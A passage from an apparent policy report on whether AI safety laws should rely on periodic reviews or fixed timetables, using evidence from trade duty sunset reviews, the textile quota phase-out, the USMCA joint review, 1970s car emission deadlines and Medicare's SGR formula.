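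This fits the prediction that the side with less at stake will often stay away and lose. But foreign producers and importers may also stay away from reviews they expect to lose anyway, so the gap between 96 and 64 percent probably exaggerates the effect of taking part. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the Commission often reviews the same product from several countries together. The 182 full reviews in the first round covered only 40 groups of products.

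Duties have become even harder to remove since then. They survived 345 of the 355 reviews the Commission completed from 2020 to 2023, or 97 percent. In 2020 they survived 71 of 75 reviews, according to the customs broker GHY's *USITC Report Highlights COVID-19’s Impact on International Trade*. In 2021 they survived all 56, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Enforcement, Trade Preferences Saw Mixed Results in 2021, Annual Report Finds*. They survived 103 of 108 in 2022 (the firm's *Trade Enforcement, Trade Preferences Saw Mixed Results in 2022, Annual Report Finds*) and 115 of 116 in 2023 (*Trade Enforcement Efforts Saw Mixed Results in 2023*).

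These totals may omit duties that lapsed because no producer responded, so the fairest comparison is with the 71 percent of defended duties that survived in the earlier period. At a 71 percent survival rate per review, a duty has a 25 percent chance of surviving four reviews over 20 years. At 97 percent, the chance is almost 90 percent. By January 2025, the number of anti-dumping and countervailing orders in force had reached a record 721, partly because of new orders, according to USTR and Commerce's *2025 Annual Subsidy Enforcement Report to Congress* (2025).

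The European Union has a similar five-year rule. EU producers can request a review if they have enough evidence, and the duty then stays in force until the review ends, which can take up to 15 months. Producers therefore benefit from getting a review even if they eventually lose it.

None of this proves that producers have captured the Commission. The American test, which Congress wrote in advance, covers harm to the domestic industry but not the duty's cost to customers, so it favours producers at every review. Some of the apparent advantage from many negotiations may therefore come from one early negotiation over the terms of all the later ones.

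An AI safety requirement could also lapse without a defender, as the 126 duties did, but the roles would be reversed. If a federal safety law expires after three years, as in the House draft, or after nine, as ARI proposes, its supporters would have to win the renewal, while companies would only have to wait. If advocates couldn't afford to take part in the review, the requirement might lapse with little debate.

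### Politicians who profit from a threat

Companies do not necessarily benefit from repeated reviews. In 1987 the law professor Fred McChesney argued that politicians can profit by threatening an industry with a costly law and then accepting contributions not to pass it, which he called rent extraction. A legislator who settles the matter permanently can no longer make the threat, so legislators may prefer arrangements that repeatedly bring companies back to negotiate.

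Temporary tax provisions are an often-cited example. In 1981 Congress created a tax credit for companies' research spending and gave it an expiry date. It renewed the credit more than a dozen times, once after a gap of a year, before making it permanent in 2015. Companies had the credit for nearly the whole period, but they had to keep lobbying for it.

McChesney's theory is one explanation for these expiry dates. Another is that budget rules make a short extension look much cheaper than a permanent credit. Both may be true, and the history of renewals alone can't show which mattered more.

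The contest model can be used to estimate roughly how much rent extraction would cancel AI companies' gain from repeated reviews. In a single negotiation, the companies expect to keep $72.9 million after lobbying costs. If there are four separate reviews and the advocates skip them, the companies keep nearly all of the $90 million, about $17 million more. But politicians can take some of this money by threatening a stricter rule at each review. If contributions and favours cost the companies more than about $17 million in total, they would have been better off with a single negotiation.

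Repeated reviews can therefore hurt safety advocates without helping incumbents. This may be why companies so often ask for regulatory certainty. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees listed certainty among companies' aims and described it as rules that "don't just fluctuate every second".

Companies can also make threats. Four interviewees considered donations and gifts an important source of influence. One pointed to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. According to this interviewee, many elected officials took the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

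### How AI companies exert influence

Wei and colleagues' study is now partly out of date because they interviewed experts before the current AI laws applied. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, the lead researcher showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Two colleagues then classified the transcripts independently.

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It includes persuading officials that the country must win a race with China, and getting them to treat a company's own safety policy as the natural starting point for a law. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in 10, and companies' control over information in 9. The status of technology executives and influence through the media each came up in 7. Even so, most of the experts did not think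 companies had already captured American AI policy.

Some of these methods work best in an early negotiation. A policy executive at a European think tank said that the stage before a law is drafted may be the most important, because it determines what the law looks like. Officials also tend to know least then, so they depend more on companies to tell them which risks matter and what rules would be reasonable.

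Incumbents' control over information probably helps them more at later reviews, which are likely to be more technical than the original debate. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing about military strategy with an army that has far more statistics and can always produce new ones. Journalists and the public are also less likely to follow a review of testing standards than a vote on whether to regulate AI at all.

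Job offers can matter whether there is one negotiation or many. An expert at an American think tank expected companies to compete to hire the staff who write the first AI rules, because of their contacts. Someone who drafts a timetable in 2027 could be working for a developer when an important step falls due in 2031.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold have since analysed AI regulation as a game between companies and governments. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply with the rules or evade them, the regulator tolerates evasion or enforces the rules more strictly, and a company may leave the market. They give capture as one reason a government might decide not to regulate. Companies can also play countries off against each other, because governments compete for AI investment. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, adds that governments use their rules to promote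 national interests in this competition.

Tullock's model omits a developer's threat to leave the country. A developer whose products a country badly wants can have a lot of influence while spending little on lobbying. It can repeat the threat at every review or save it for the month before a scheduled requirement takes effect. The threat is most believable when the developer has somewhere better to go, so a timetable that one country adopts alone may be easier to attack than one that several adopt together.

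### When incumbents write the timetable

Incumbents can gain a lot from a single negotiation if it takes place when they are strongest. In the contest model, they win such a negotiation 90 percent of the time, and a timetable that nobody can change then protects the loose requirement they won.

Incumbents can also shape the details of rules. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues about industry attempts to weaken the EU AI Act by broadening its exemption for open-source models and raising its computing thresholds. Two others described how Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. With a timetable, companies can accept strict requirements in principle but schedule the most costly ones last, as happened when the textile trade was opened up. This gives them years of light requirements and another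 chance to fight the expensive ones before they begin.

A lenient timetable could protect the companies even after a serious accident. Suppose an accident makes advocates and their new supporters willing to fight as hard as the companies, so that both sides have $90 million at stake. At an ordinary review, the advocates would have a 50 percent chance of winning a stricter requirement. But if the law makes any change to the timetable 7.7 times as hard as defending it, their chance is only about 12 percent. The same rule that would make it harder for companies to weaken a strict requirement also makes it harder for the public to tighten a lenient one.

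Which arrangement each side should prefer therefore depends on timing. Advocates gain most from a firm timetable when public concern is unusually high, because they can get strict steps into the law before attention fades. If they are weak now but expect concern to grow, they should prefer regular reviews, provided they have the resources to attend them. A developer that expects future legislators to be less friendly might instead welcome a long, settled timetable while it can still influence what goes into it.

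## Do trade schedules outlast the industries they expose?

Companies that accept a timetable with its costly steps at the end have another chance to fight those steps before they take effect. Trade agreements provide the longest record of whether such steps survive, because governments have often promised to open protected industries to foreign competition by set dates, and many of those dates have passed.

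### Ten years to end the textile quotas

From the early 1960s, rich countries limited imports of cloth and clothing from poorer ones. Under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, which began in 1974, an importing country could set a separate quota for each product from each exporting country. These quotas conflicted with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on world trade since 1947. GATT preferred tariffs to limits on quantity and required members to treat all trading partners equally, according to its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO).

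Governments described the arrangement as temporary but renewed it in 1977, 1981 and 1986, then extended it until the end of 1994. This was a form of periodic renegotiation, and the importing countries kept their quota system every time.

The Agreement on Textiles and Clothing replaced the arrangement on 1 January 1995 and set a ten-year timetable. The International Trade Administration's *WTO Agreement on Textiles and Clothing (ATC)* (2022) describes the timetable's two parts. Importing countries had to "integrate" products in steps, which meant moving them under ordinary trade rules and giving up any quotas on them. In the meantime, the remaining quotas had to grow faster than before. The table shows each step as a share of a country's 1990 import volume, and how the faster growth affected two quotas that had previously grown by 6 percent and 1 percent a year.

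| Date | Share integrated | Total so far | New yearly growth of a 6% quota | New yearly growth of a 1% quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1995 | 16% | 16% | 6.96% | 1.16% |
| 1 January 1998 | 17% | 33% | 8.70% | 1.45% |
| 1 January 2002 | 18% | 51% | 11.05% | 1.84% |
| 1 January 2005 | 49% | 100% | No quota | No quota |

Over the ten years to the end of 2004, the first quota would have more than doubled, while the second would have grown by only 16 percent. Because the formula multiplied the old growth rates, the quotas that importing countries had kept tightest loosened the least.

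Importing countries also chose which products to integrate first. The WTO's *Agreement on Textiles and Clothing (ATC)* required the first step to include products from each of four groups: tops and yarns, fabrics, made-up textile products, and clothing. But those products did not have to be under quota, and the agreement's list included many that importing countries had never restricted. A country with quotas on less than 49 percent of its 1990 volume could in principle have met the first three steps without removing any quotas.

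The United States and the European Union came fairly close to doing this in the first two steps, and kept most of their quotas on clothing until the end. The Congressional Research Service's *Textile and Apparel Quota Phaseout* describes the final stage as large in volume and consisting of products governments had left until last because they were sensitive at home. The rules allowed this back-loading, and it probably made the agreement easier to sign, since the largest losses were ten years away.

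### The fight over the last step

In March 2004, textile associations from the United States, Turkey and Mexico called on governments to keep the quotas until the end of 2007. Some exporting countries had reason to agree, because a quota limited what a country could sell but also reserved part of the market for it. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, expected the end of quotas to benefit exporters in countries with the most competitive industries, and many smaller exporters feared that this meant China.

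The WTO's members did not agree to an extension. The agreement and all restrictions under it ended on 1 January 2005, according to the WTO. American textile companies could lobby Congress and the president, but neither could extend the agreement without the other members, including the exporting countries that stood to gain most from its expiry.

The companies had more success with a rule that China accepted when it joined the WTO in December 2001. Until the end of 2008, other members could limit the growth of China's textile exports if these disrupted their markets. They could generally hold growth to 7.5 percent a year.

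Analysts had predicted a dramatic shift of production to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Clothing and Textile Trade with China and the World*. American imports of textiles and clothing from China rose from about $15 billion in 2004 to about $22 billion in 2005. Total imports of these goods rose by only about 7 percent, so China gained mainly at the expense of other exporters.

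The United States began imposing new limits on Chinese goods in May 2005. In June the EU negotiated limits on ten of the 35 categories it had just opened, allowing growth of 8 to 12.5 percent a year. European shops had already ordered much more than that, and by late August about 80 million garments were stuck at the border. The EU and China agreed in September to release them. In November the United States and China agreed on limits for 34 categories.

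The European limits ended on 31 December 2007 and the American ones on 31 December 2008. Neither government renewed them, although the EU monitored Chinese shipments for another year. American imports from China were about $33 billion in 2008 and about $38 billion in 2010.

The timetable therefore held to the day for most exporters, while the most sensitive Chinese goods remained restricted for another three or four years. The industry had asked to keep the whole system for three more years and instead got slower growth in selected imports from China. This was a real concession, because China was the competitor it feared most, and governments also kept tariffs on clothing much higher than those on most industrial goods. But the extra limits expired on the date that China and the other members had agreed in 2001.

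The timetable was less successful at preventing conflict. The first two steps passed fairly quietly because they cost the protected companies little, and most of the fighting came in 2004 and 2005. But the companies, which had won every earlier renewal of the quota system, failed to keep the quotas this time. No other case comes as close to trying both periodic renegotiation and a fixed timetable on the same industry.

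The comparison is still imperfect because the timetable was part of a much larger bargain, in which developing countries accepted new rules on patents and services that rich countries wanted. Governments willing to make that bargain may already have cared less about textile companies than their predecessors did in the 1970s.

The industry had also become weaker. American employment in textiles and clothing fell from about 1.5 million in 1995 to about 650,000 in 2005. The timetable can't have caused most of this decline, since the most important quotas were still in place. Automation and imports from Mexico were important causes. But when the last step fell due, the companies had far fewer workers, and so fewer voters behind them, than when they had accepted the timetable.

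### Whether GATT helped a government resist its own companies

One country's experience with textiles can't show how its government would have behaved without an international agreement. Staiger and Tabellini (1999) approached this problem in *Do Gatt Rules Help Governments Make Domestic Commitments?* by comparing two kinds of US government decisions.

The first concerned the Tokyo Round, a set of GATT negotiations that ended in 1979. Its members agreed to cut tariffs by a formula,

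z = 14x/(14 + x),

where x is the old tariff and z the new one, both in percent. A 14 percent tariff would fall to 7 percent, and a 28 percent tariff to about 9 percent. Each government could negotiate exclusions for particular industries, and then phased in its cuts over up to eight years from 1980. Companies knew the result well in advance, and GATT rules made it difficult for the government to change its mind.

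The other decisions came under the "escape clause", which lets a government protect an industry temporarily if imports are seriously harming it. In the United States, an industry petitions the International Trade Commission, and if the Commission finds serious injury, the president decides whether to act. By then, many workers and companies have already decided whether to stay in the industry. The president could reconsider the protection every year, and an industry whose petition failed could usually file another after one year.

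The 1999 paper found that GATT rules helped the government make commitments to American companies that it couldn't have made otherwise. *The Economics of GATT* (Staiger 1999) explains that decisions in the Tokyo Round responded more to the costs that protection would cause by distorting production.

An earlier study, Staiger and Tabellini (1991), in *Rules versus Discretion in Trade Policy*, sets out the reasoning behind this kind of test. A tariff encourages workers to stay in an industry that they would otherwise leave. A government that can commit itself takes this into account, but one that decides after workers have stayed or left will ignore it. In a simplified form of their model, the tariff t that a government able to commit would choose satisfies

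ln[t/(1 + t)] = ln L + ln J − ln C − W.

Here L is the industry's share of the workforce, J measures how badly imports have hurt its workers and how much the government cares about them, and C is the share of national income spent on the product. W is the industry's wage bill divided by spending on the product, and represents the cost of keeping workers in the wrong industry. A government that can't commit leaves out W. For example, if W is 0.3 and a government that can't commit would choose a 20 percent tariff, one that can commit would choose about 14 percent.

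The 1991 study therefore tested whether W reduced protection in the Tokyo Round but not under the escape clause. It used 40 presidential decisions, 15 of which led to protection, and the exclusions for 201 manufacturing sectors with tariffs above 5 percent.

As the theory predicts, W never significantly reduced protection under the escape clause. In the Tokyo Round, it significantly reduced protection in only one of four versions of the calculation. When the researchers used the industry's average wage instead of W, the results fitted the theory in both settings. But the Tokyo Round calculations explained no more than 15 percent of the variation in exclusions, and Staiger and Tabellini called their evidence "far from conclusive". The 1999 paper reached a firmer conclusion, but it still compared only these two settings in one country.

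The economist Michael Moore, commenting on the 1991 study, pointed out that the two procedures involve different institutions and decision-makers, so the ability to commit may not explain the whole difference. He suggested comparing escape-clause decisions with anti-dumping decisions instead, since the Commission makes both. He also noted that theories of lobbying predict more protection when politicians have more discretion, so generally lower tariffs under fixed rules would not show whether the cause was a commitment problem or lobbying. The test of W was useful because Moore knew of no lobbying theory that made the same prediction.

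Richard Clarida, the other commentator, raised a problem more relevant to capture. People often defend presidential discretion by arguing that a president depends less on any one industry than the congressional committee chairmen who would write a fixed rule. Clarida thought the costs of discretion might outweigh this advantage, but neither arrangement was clearly better if companies could influence the rules.

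The 1991 study also bears directly on repeated negotiation, because it found that industries were more likely to get protection if they had already brought an escape-clause case to a president. Perhaps they had learned how to argue their case, or officials found it harder to refuse them twice. Or the industries that kept applying may have been the ones with the strongest political support.

These studies show how the government decided whom to protect, and don't track whether the scheduled tariff cuts survived. They support the view that an external agreement can make a government consider the long-term costs of giving in to an industry, but they cannot show how often a government would keep an expensive promise.

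### Bindings and retaliation

Under GATT, a government "binds" a tariff by promising not to raise it above a stated level. To exceed that level later, it normally has to offer its trading partners compensation, or they may withdraw concessions of similar value. Staiger writes that there is no "world jail", so an agreement lasts only while each government expects to lose more from retaliation than it would gain by breaking its promise.

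Retaliation therefore provides the kind of penalty that a government needed in the preparation game described earlier. It also draws exporters into lobbying. If the United States keeps out foreign cloth and another country responds by taxing American aircraft or soybeans, aircraft makers and farmers have a reason to oppose the textile companies. GATT's members cut the average tariff on industrial goods from over 40 percent to below 4 percent in eight rounds of negotiation, and support from exporters who wanted access to foreign markets was probably essential.

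The system also has an escape clause for governments that need relief. It allows temporary protection without ending the whole agreement, as the special rule on Chinese textiles did in 2005. But each delay may do harm beyond the industry concerned. Staiger argues that governments keep to existing cuts partly because they expect to gain from future ones. If they stop expecting further cuts, the ones they have already made may become harder to sustain.

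### The six-year review in North America

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement on 1 July 2020, and its continuation depends on regular reviews. The first Trump administration proposed that it expire after five years unless renewed. Canada and Mexico objected that this would discourage investment, and the three countries settled on a 16-year term with a joint review after six years.

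According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026), if all three heads of government confirm in writing that they want to continue, the agreement runs for another 16 years and the next review takes place within six years. If any of them refuses, the three countries must hold a review every year until they agree to an extension or the agreement expires on 1 July 2036. They can also extend it between reviews. A country can leave at any time with six months' notice, so it can threaten the agreement without waiting for a review.

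Robert Lighthizer, then the US Trade Representative, defended the review in 2019 as a way to avoid becoming "hostage to outdated rules". Jamieson Greer, who holds the same office in the second Trump administration, reports in *Opening Statement for House Ways and Means and Senate Finance Committees* (2025) that his office received 1,514 written comments and heard nearly 150 witnesses over three days in preparation for the first review. Many supported an extension, but almost all the written comments asked for some improvement. The table lists some of these requests.

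| Who took part | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Specialty Steel Industry of North America | Stricter rules on which products count as North American if they contain specialty metals |
| United Auto Workers | Wider coverage for the agreement's rapid procedure on workers' rights |
| US Chamber of Commerce | A quick way to notify companies that face a complaint under that procedure |
| Consumer Technology Association | No changes to the rules on digital trade |
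| Public Citizen, a consumer group | Removal of digital rules that might stop governments restricting data flows |
| Fishing organisations | Action on conservation rules that are stricter for American than for Canadian lobster fishers |

Textile companies, whose protective quotas ended in 2005, also took part. The industry sends 53 percent of its exports to Mexico and Canada, according to the Washington Examiner's *Preserving deal with Mexico and Canada is key*. In June 2026 the industry wanted the three countries to extend the agreement and allow fewer exceptions to the "yarn-forward" rule, which generally gives clothing duty-free treatment only if its yarn comes from within the region. NCTO's *U.S. Textile Industry Urges Stronger USMCA Rules* (2025) had already welcomed the review as a chance to strengthen the agreement. The timetable ended the quotas, but the remaining companies still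 seek protection through other trade rules.

Unions, consumer groups and small producers all testified, which suggests that a well-publicised review can include more than incumbents. But their testimony may not influence the result, and no one can yet say which requests will reach a final agreement.

The US government had its own long list of goals, including better access to Canada's dairy market, changes to Mexico's energy policy, and less protection for European cheese names in Mexico. Japan Today's *U.S. declines to extend North American trade deal* adds that the administration demanded 50 percent American content in cars built in North America, while carmakers' groups wanted the three-country agreement and its duty-free trade to continue. In this case the government was pressing for a change that part of the industry feared would raise its costs.

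On 1 July 2026 Canada and Mexico supported a 16-year extension of the USMCA, but the United States refused to renew it "in its current form", according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) emphasises that the agreement remains fully in force. The United States therefore kept all its existing rights and gained annual opportunities to ask for more. The refusal also left companies unsure which rules would apply to factories they expected to operate beyond 2036.

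The United States has since negotiated separately with its two partners. It held a third round of talks with Mexico in July on steel, cars, agriculture, labour and other subjects, according to USTR's *Joint Statement from Ambassador Jamieson Greer and Mexican Secretary of Economy* (2026). Talks with Canada collapsed on 21 August, and extra American duties of 50 percent on a range of Canadian goods took effect the next day. These duties apply even to goods that qualify under the USMCA, according to The Rio Times' *US-Canada Tariff Talks Face a 50% Deadline* (2026). Mendoza's *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (2026) reports that they cover about $20 billion of goods.

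The three countries had not agreed to an extension by early December. On 22 November Greer said that the United States and Canada were "fairly close on finding a landing zone", but he objected to Canada's decision to admit more Chinese electric cars, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. trade chief sees progress in Canada talks, raises China concerns* (2026). CityNews' *Trade negotiator says interim deal possible after U.S. midterms sent clear message* (2026) reports that on 2 December Canada's chief negotiator hoped for an interim agreement. President Trump has threatened to double tariffs on Canadian cars, trucks and parts to 50 percent on 1 January 2027 but has not yet signed the order.

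The president imposed the new duties under other American laws and could have done so even if the USMCA had no review, so the review is not to blame for all of this. The dispute also weakens the case for fixed commitments, because the promise of duty-free trade was not due to expire before 2036 and still did not protect the Canadian goods on the list. Canada's retaliation has not so far persuaded the United States to remove the duties. Retaliation seems to be a weak deterrent against a country that has a much larger economy and a leader willing to accept the cost. Even so, Greer noted in November that most trade between the two countries remained duty-free.

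The review did add a known date by which the United States had to decide on renewal, and a way to withhold its consent without leaving the agreement. In the trade game Matsuyama analysed, companies benefit from expecting to renegotiate. Here the United States, the largest government involved, benefited too, and used the review to raise subjects as unrelated as cheese names and online streaming.

### From tariffs to AI requirements

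The most useful warning for AI is how importing countries chose which products to open first. Suppose a law lists 20 safeguards and requires developers to adopt ten by 2029 and the rest by 2031. A developer could begin with the documents it already publishes and leave the expensive protection of its model weights until last. By 2029 it would have adopted half the safeguards but might have done very little of the work. Legislators could avoid this by naming the safeguards due at each step, but they would then have to decide years in advance which ones mattered most.

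Trade also suggests that a timetable can survive a limited delay. The extra limits on Chinese textiles covered selected goods, allowed imports to keep growing and had an end date. A similar exception for AI might give companies another year to meet one requirement that had proved unexpectedly difficult, while leaving the others in force. Such an exception would be harder to keep narrow, because customs officers can count shirts, but a regulator may have to rely on a developer to explain why its model cannot meet a safety test.

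Trade schedules and timetables for AI safety requirements have very different political support. Foreign textile exporters knew what they would gain when the quotas ended, and their governments could insist on it. American retailers wanted cheaper clothing, and American exporters wanted other countries to honor their own trade commitments. A stricter AI requirement mostly benefits people who will never know that it prevented an accident, and no foreign government has an automatic right to retaliate if the United States postpones a domestic testing rule.

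Other countries might respond by relaxing their own AI rules, but this would work differently from a retaliatory tariff. A tariff hurts exporters in the country that broke its promise, so they press their government to keep it. Weaker foreign safety rules would save that country's AI developers money in foreign markets, while the public in all of these countries faced more risk.

Governments could try to create a stronger penalty by tying AI safety commitments to something companies value, such as access to foreign customers or computer chips. Developers that have already met a requirement might also defend it against less prepared rivals. But the dispute with Canada is a reason to be cautious about relying on foreign pressure, because the United States is also home to the companies with the most advanced AI models.

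Finally, the companies facing an AI timetable are likely to become stronger before its last step. American textile employment more than halved as the quotas ended, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have been growing faster than most forecasters expected. If these companies accept a requirement in 2027 that takes effect in 2033, they may by then have much more money to fight it, and governments may depend on their products for many more services.

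## Do regulatory deadlines hold when they arrive?

Most domestic rules, unlike the end of the textile quotas, have no foreign governments to defend them. When a step in an ordinary law falls due, the people who could postpone it usually answer to voters who include the regulated companies' workers and customers.

Of four well-known timetables in environmental and health policy, two slipped and two have largely held. The two that slipped were a 1970 US order for carmakers to cut exhaust emissions by 90 percent within about five years, and a 1997 US formula to limit what doctors earn from Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The two that have largely held are the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the EU's limit on industrial carbon emissions, which falls every year.

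After a missed deadline, a government may abandon the requirement, or postpone it and enforce it later. Congress scrapped the Medicare formula, whereas carmakers eventually met most of the 1970 limits.

### Ninety percent cleaner cars

Congress wrote the car limits into the Clean Air Act itself because it was dissatisfied with earlier progress, according to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history from the makers of emission controls. New cars had to emit 90 percent less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than 1970 models by the 1975 model year, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models by 1976. *Milestones*, a chronology of American vehicle regulation, gives the resulting limits as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. The penalty was up to $10,000 a car, more than twice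 the typical price of a new one at the time.

The large American carmakers did not know how to meet these limits in 1970. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, said the bill could prevent the continued production of automobiles. Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* also quotes Earnest Starkman, a vice president of General Motors (GM), who told Congress in 1972 that fitting catalytic converters to every 1975 model could conceivably stop the company's entire production. (A catalytic converter turns harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones.)

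The law allowed one kind of delay, a one-year suspension of the limits, which the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could grant if carmakers could not comply. In *Establishing the State of the Art*, Vinsel calls this a safety valve and describes the hearings the agency held between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to use it. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, refused the carmakers' first request in 1972. They sued, and a federal appeals court told him to reconsider. The judges thought that wrongly refusing a delay could do more damage than wrongly granting one.

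| Date | Who granted the delay | Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1973 | EPA | From 1975 to 1976 | No change |
| July 1973 | EPA | No change | From 1976 to 1977 |
| June 1974 | Congress | To 1977 | To 1978 |
| March 1975 | EPA | To 1978 | No change |
| August 1977 | Congress | Hydrocarbons to 1980, carbon monoxide to 1981 | To 1981, at a looser limit of 1.0 gram |

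Cars met the original hydrocarbon limit five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six years late, although the EPA let some models exceed the carbon monoxide limit for another two years. Congress came close to abandoning the nitrogen oxide limit, which the same section of the law had set. It loosened that limit in 1977 and did not restore the original 0.4 grams until it amended the Act in 1990, with effect from the 1994 model year.

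The delays were less complete than the table suggests, because Ruckelshaus attached conditions to the first one. *Time* described his decision as a compromise that gave the industry an extra year to meet the full requirements but imposed interim ones. The national interim limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide were about 63 and 56 percent below the 1970 levels implied by the law, so carmakers still had to make well over half the required reduction on the original date. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) credits the law with bringing in the first catalytic converters in 1975 and a more advanced type, which also controls nitrogen oxides, in 1981. GM kept its factories running while fitting converters to its 1975 models.

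If the roughly 10 million new cars of one model year each drove 100,000 miles over their lifetimes, meeting the interim limits instead of the final ones would have added about 1.1 million tonnes of hydrocarbons and 11.6 million tonnes of carbon monoxide. The interim limits lasted five model years. Cars pollute more as they age, so the true figures could be quite different, but the delay clearly increased pollution.

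Some of the reasons for the later delays were new. The oil crisis that began in 1973 made fuel economy a national priority, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Time for a U-Turn* (2017) describes it as an opportunity that carmakers used. In 1975 Russell Train, who had succeeded Ruckelshaus, was concerned that cars with converters emitted a mist of sulphuric acid. President Gerald Ford repeated this concern when he argued against stricter limits in a statement that year (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975). He also wanted cars to be at least 40 percent more fuel-efficient by 1980, and worried about inflation and unemployment in the car industry. Nobody had known about the acid in 1970, so it was a legitimate reason to reconsider. A road experiment later in 1975 found much lower concentrations than the EPA had feared, but Train had already granted the delay.

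The 1977 delay had more to do with the industry's own choices. That August, carmakers were about to start building 1978 models that exceeded that year's limits. If Congress had done nothing, the government would have had to fine the companies enormous sums or let the assembly lines stop. As in the preparation game, the industry's lack of preparation had made enforcement too disruptive.

### Honda

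One carmaker, Honda, had already developed an engine, the CVCC, that burned fuel cleanly enough to need no catalytic converter. In EPA tests in late 1972, its hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions were well below the 1975 limits, but it emitted about 0.9 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, which would have exceeded the 1976 limit. Honda began selling the engine in the United States in the 1975 Civic.

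This undermined the claim that the first limits were technically impossible, and gave Honda a product that would have been worth more if the government had enforced those limits. But Honda sold only about 100,000 cars in the United States in 1975, in a market of more than 8 million. If the EPA had stopped Honda's rivals from selling cars, Honda could not have supplied most of their customers, whereas the earlier example of two companies assumed that buyers could switch to the one that was ready.

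Honda also licensed the engine to other carmakers, including Ford. In principle this could have solved the capacity problem, but redesigning engines and refitting factories takes years. An AI developer could share a safety technique with rivals much faster than Honda could share an engine, if the technique is mainly software. That advantage would be smaller if compliance required secure data centres or specialised chips.

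Honda was also a foreign company with few American workers in 1973, so its interest in strict limits carried little weight in Congress compared with the jobs at Ford, GM and Chrysler.

### Medicare and the cuts that never came

Congress adopted the sustainable growth rate formula in 1997 to stop Medicare's spending on doctors from growing much faster than the economy. Each year officials compared total spending on doctors with a target linked to economic growth. If spending exceeded the target, the formula reduced the fee for every service.

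Medicare's Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) formula set no dates for particular payment levels, but it worked like a timetable because it fixed in advance how and when payments to doctors would be cut, and a cut took effect unless Congress intervened. Payments were cut by about 5 percent in 2002. Congress then overrode the formula every year from 2003, according to Brookings' *A primer on Medicare physician payment reform and the SGR*. Relias Media's *Congress Repeals Sustainable Growth Rate* counts 17 short-term laws that blocked the cuts.

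Doctors had no useful way to prepare for the cuts. Because each doctor's fees depended on the whole group's spending, the formula gave no individual doctor a reason to spend less. If half a million doctors share a budget and one of them does $10,000 less work to help keep within it, she loses the full $10,000, while the saving is worth 2 cents to each doctor. A frugal doctor also would not have gained business from an extravagant one when the cut arrived, since both would have received the same lower fee.

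Each override also made the next cut harder to accept. Congress usually raised or froze fees for a few months or a year, and then they were due to fall to the level the formula would have set without any override. If a formula calls for a 5 percent cut every year and Congress freezes fees each time, the pending cut grows from 5 percent in the first year to about 19 percent in the fourth. MedPAC advises Congress on Medicare, and its *Review of CMS's preliminary estimate of the 2015 update* (2014) puts the cut due in April 2014 at 24.1 percent. The cut due a year later was 21.2 percent.

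A cut of that size would probably have led many doctors to turn away Medicare patients, so Congress had strong reason to prevent it. When Congress missed a deadline in June 2010, Medicare briefly paid the lower fees, and Congress then restored the difference retroactively.

Congress repealed the formula in April 2015, with large majorities of both parties in favor. *SGR Repealed In Historic Bipartisan Agreement* (2015) reports that repeal had been a priority for medical associations for more than a decade. In practice, the schedule had turned into periodic renegotiation, sometimes several times a year, so the political conflict kept recurring instead of ending or moving to a single later date. The research tax credit followed much the same pattern.

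Relias Media estimates that the overrides cost $150 billion over about a decade, while House Ways and Means Committee Democrats' *Repealing and Replacing the SGR* (2015) puts the cost at nearly $170 billion since 2003. These figures compare actual spending with what Medicare would have spent if the cuts had happened, which few people expected. Congress also paid for some of the overrides with savings elsewhere. According to American Action Forum, the last two laws both included such offsets, and disagreement over offsets had held up a permanent repeal in early 2014.

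The formula may still have had some effect. Congress never raised fees by more than 2.2 percent in a year between 2003 and 2014, and doctors' groups put much of their energy into avoiding cuts when they might have been asking for larger increases. According to American Action Forum's *Explaining the Medicare Sustainable Growth Rate*, annual spending had been below the formula's targets since 2010, and cumulative spending was back on target in 2014. The formula still required fee cuts of more than 20 percent. It is hard to know how much low fees held down spending, since growth in health spending slowed across the American economy in those years.

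An AI law could have the same problem if missed steps accumulate. Suppose a law requires developers to halve successful attacks on their models' safeguards every year, and legislators waive the first three steps but leave the fourth in place. Developers would then have to make a sixteenfold improvement in a single year, and they could fairly say that no one had shown it was possible. It would be better for legislators to reset the later steps when they first postpone one.

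### The ozone treaty and DuPont

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners, and manufacturers also used them in spray cans and foam. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998.

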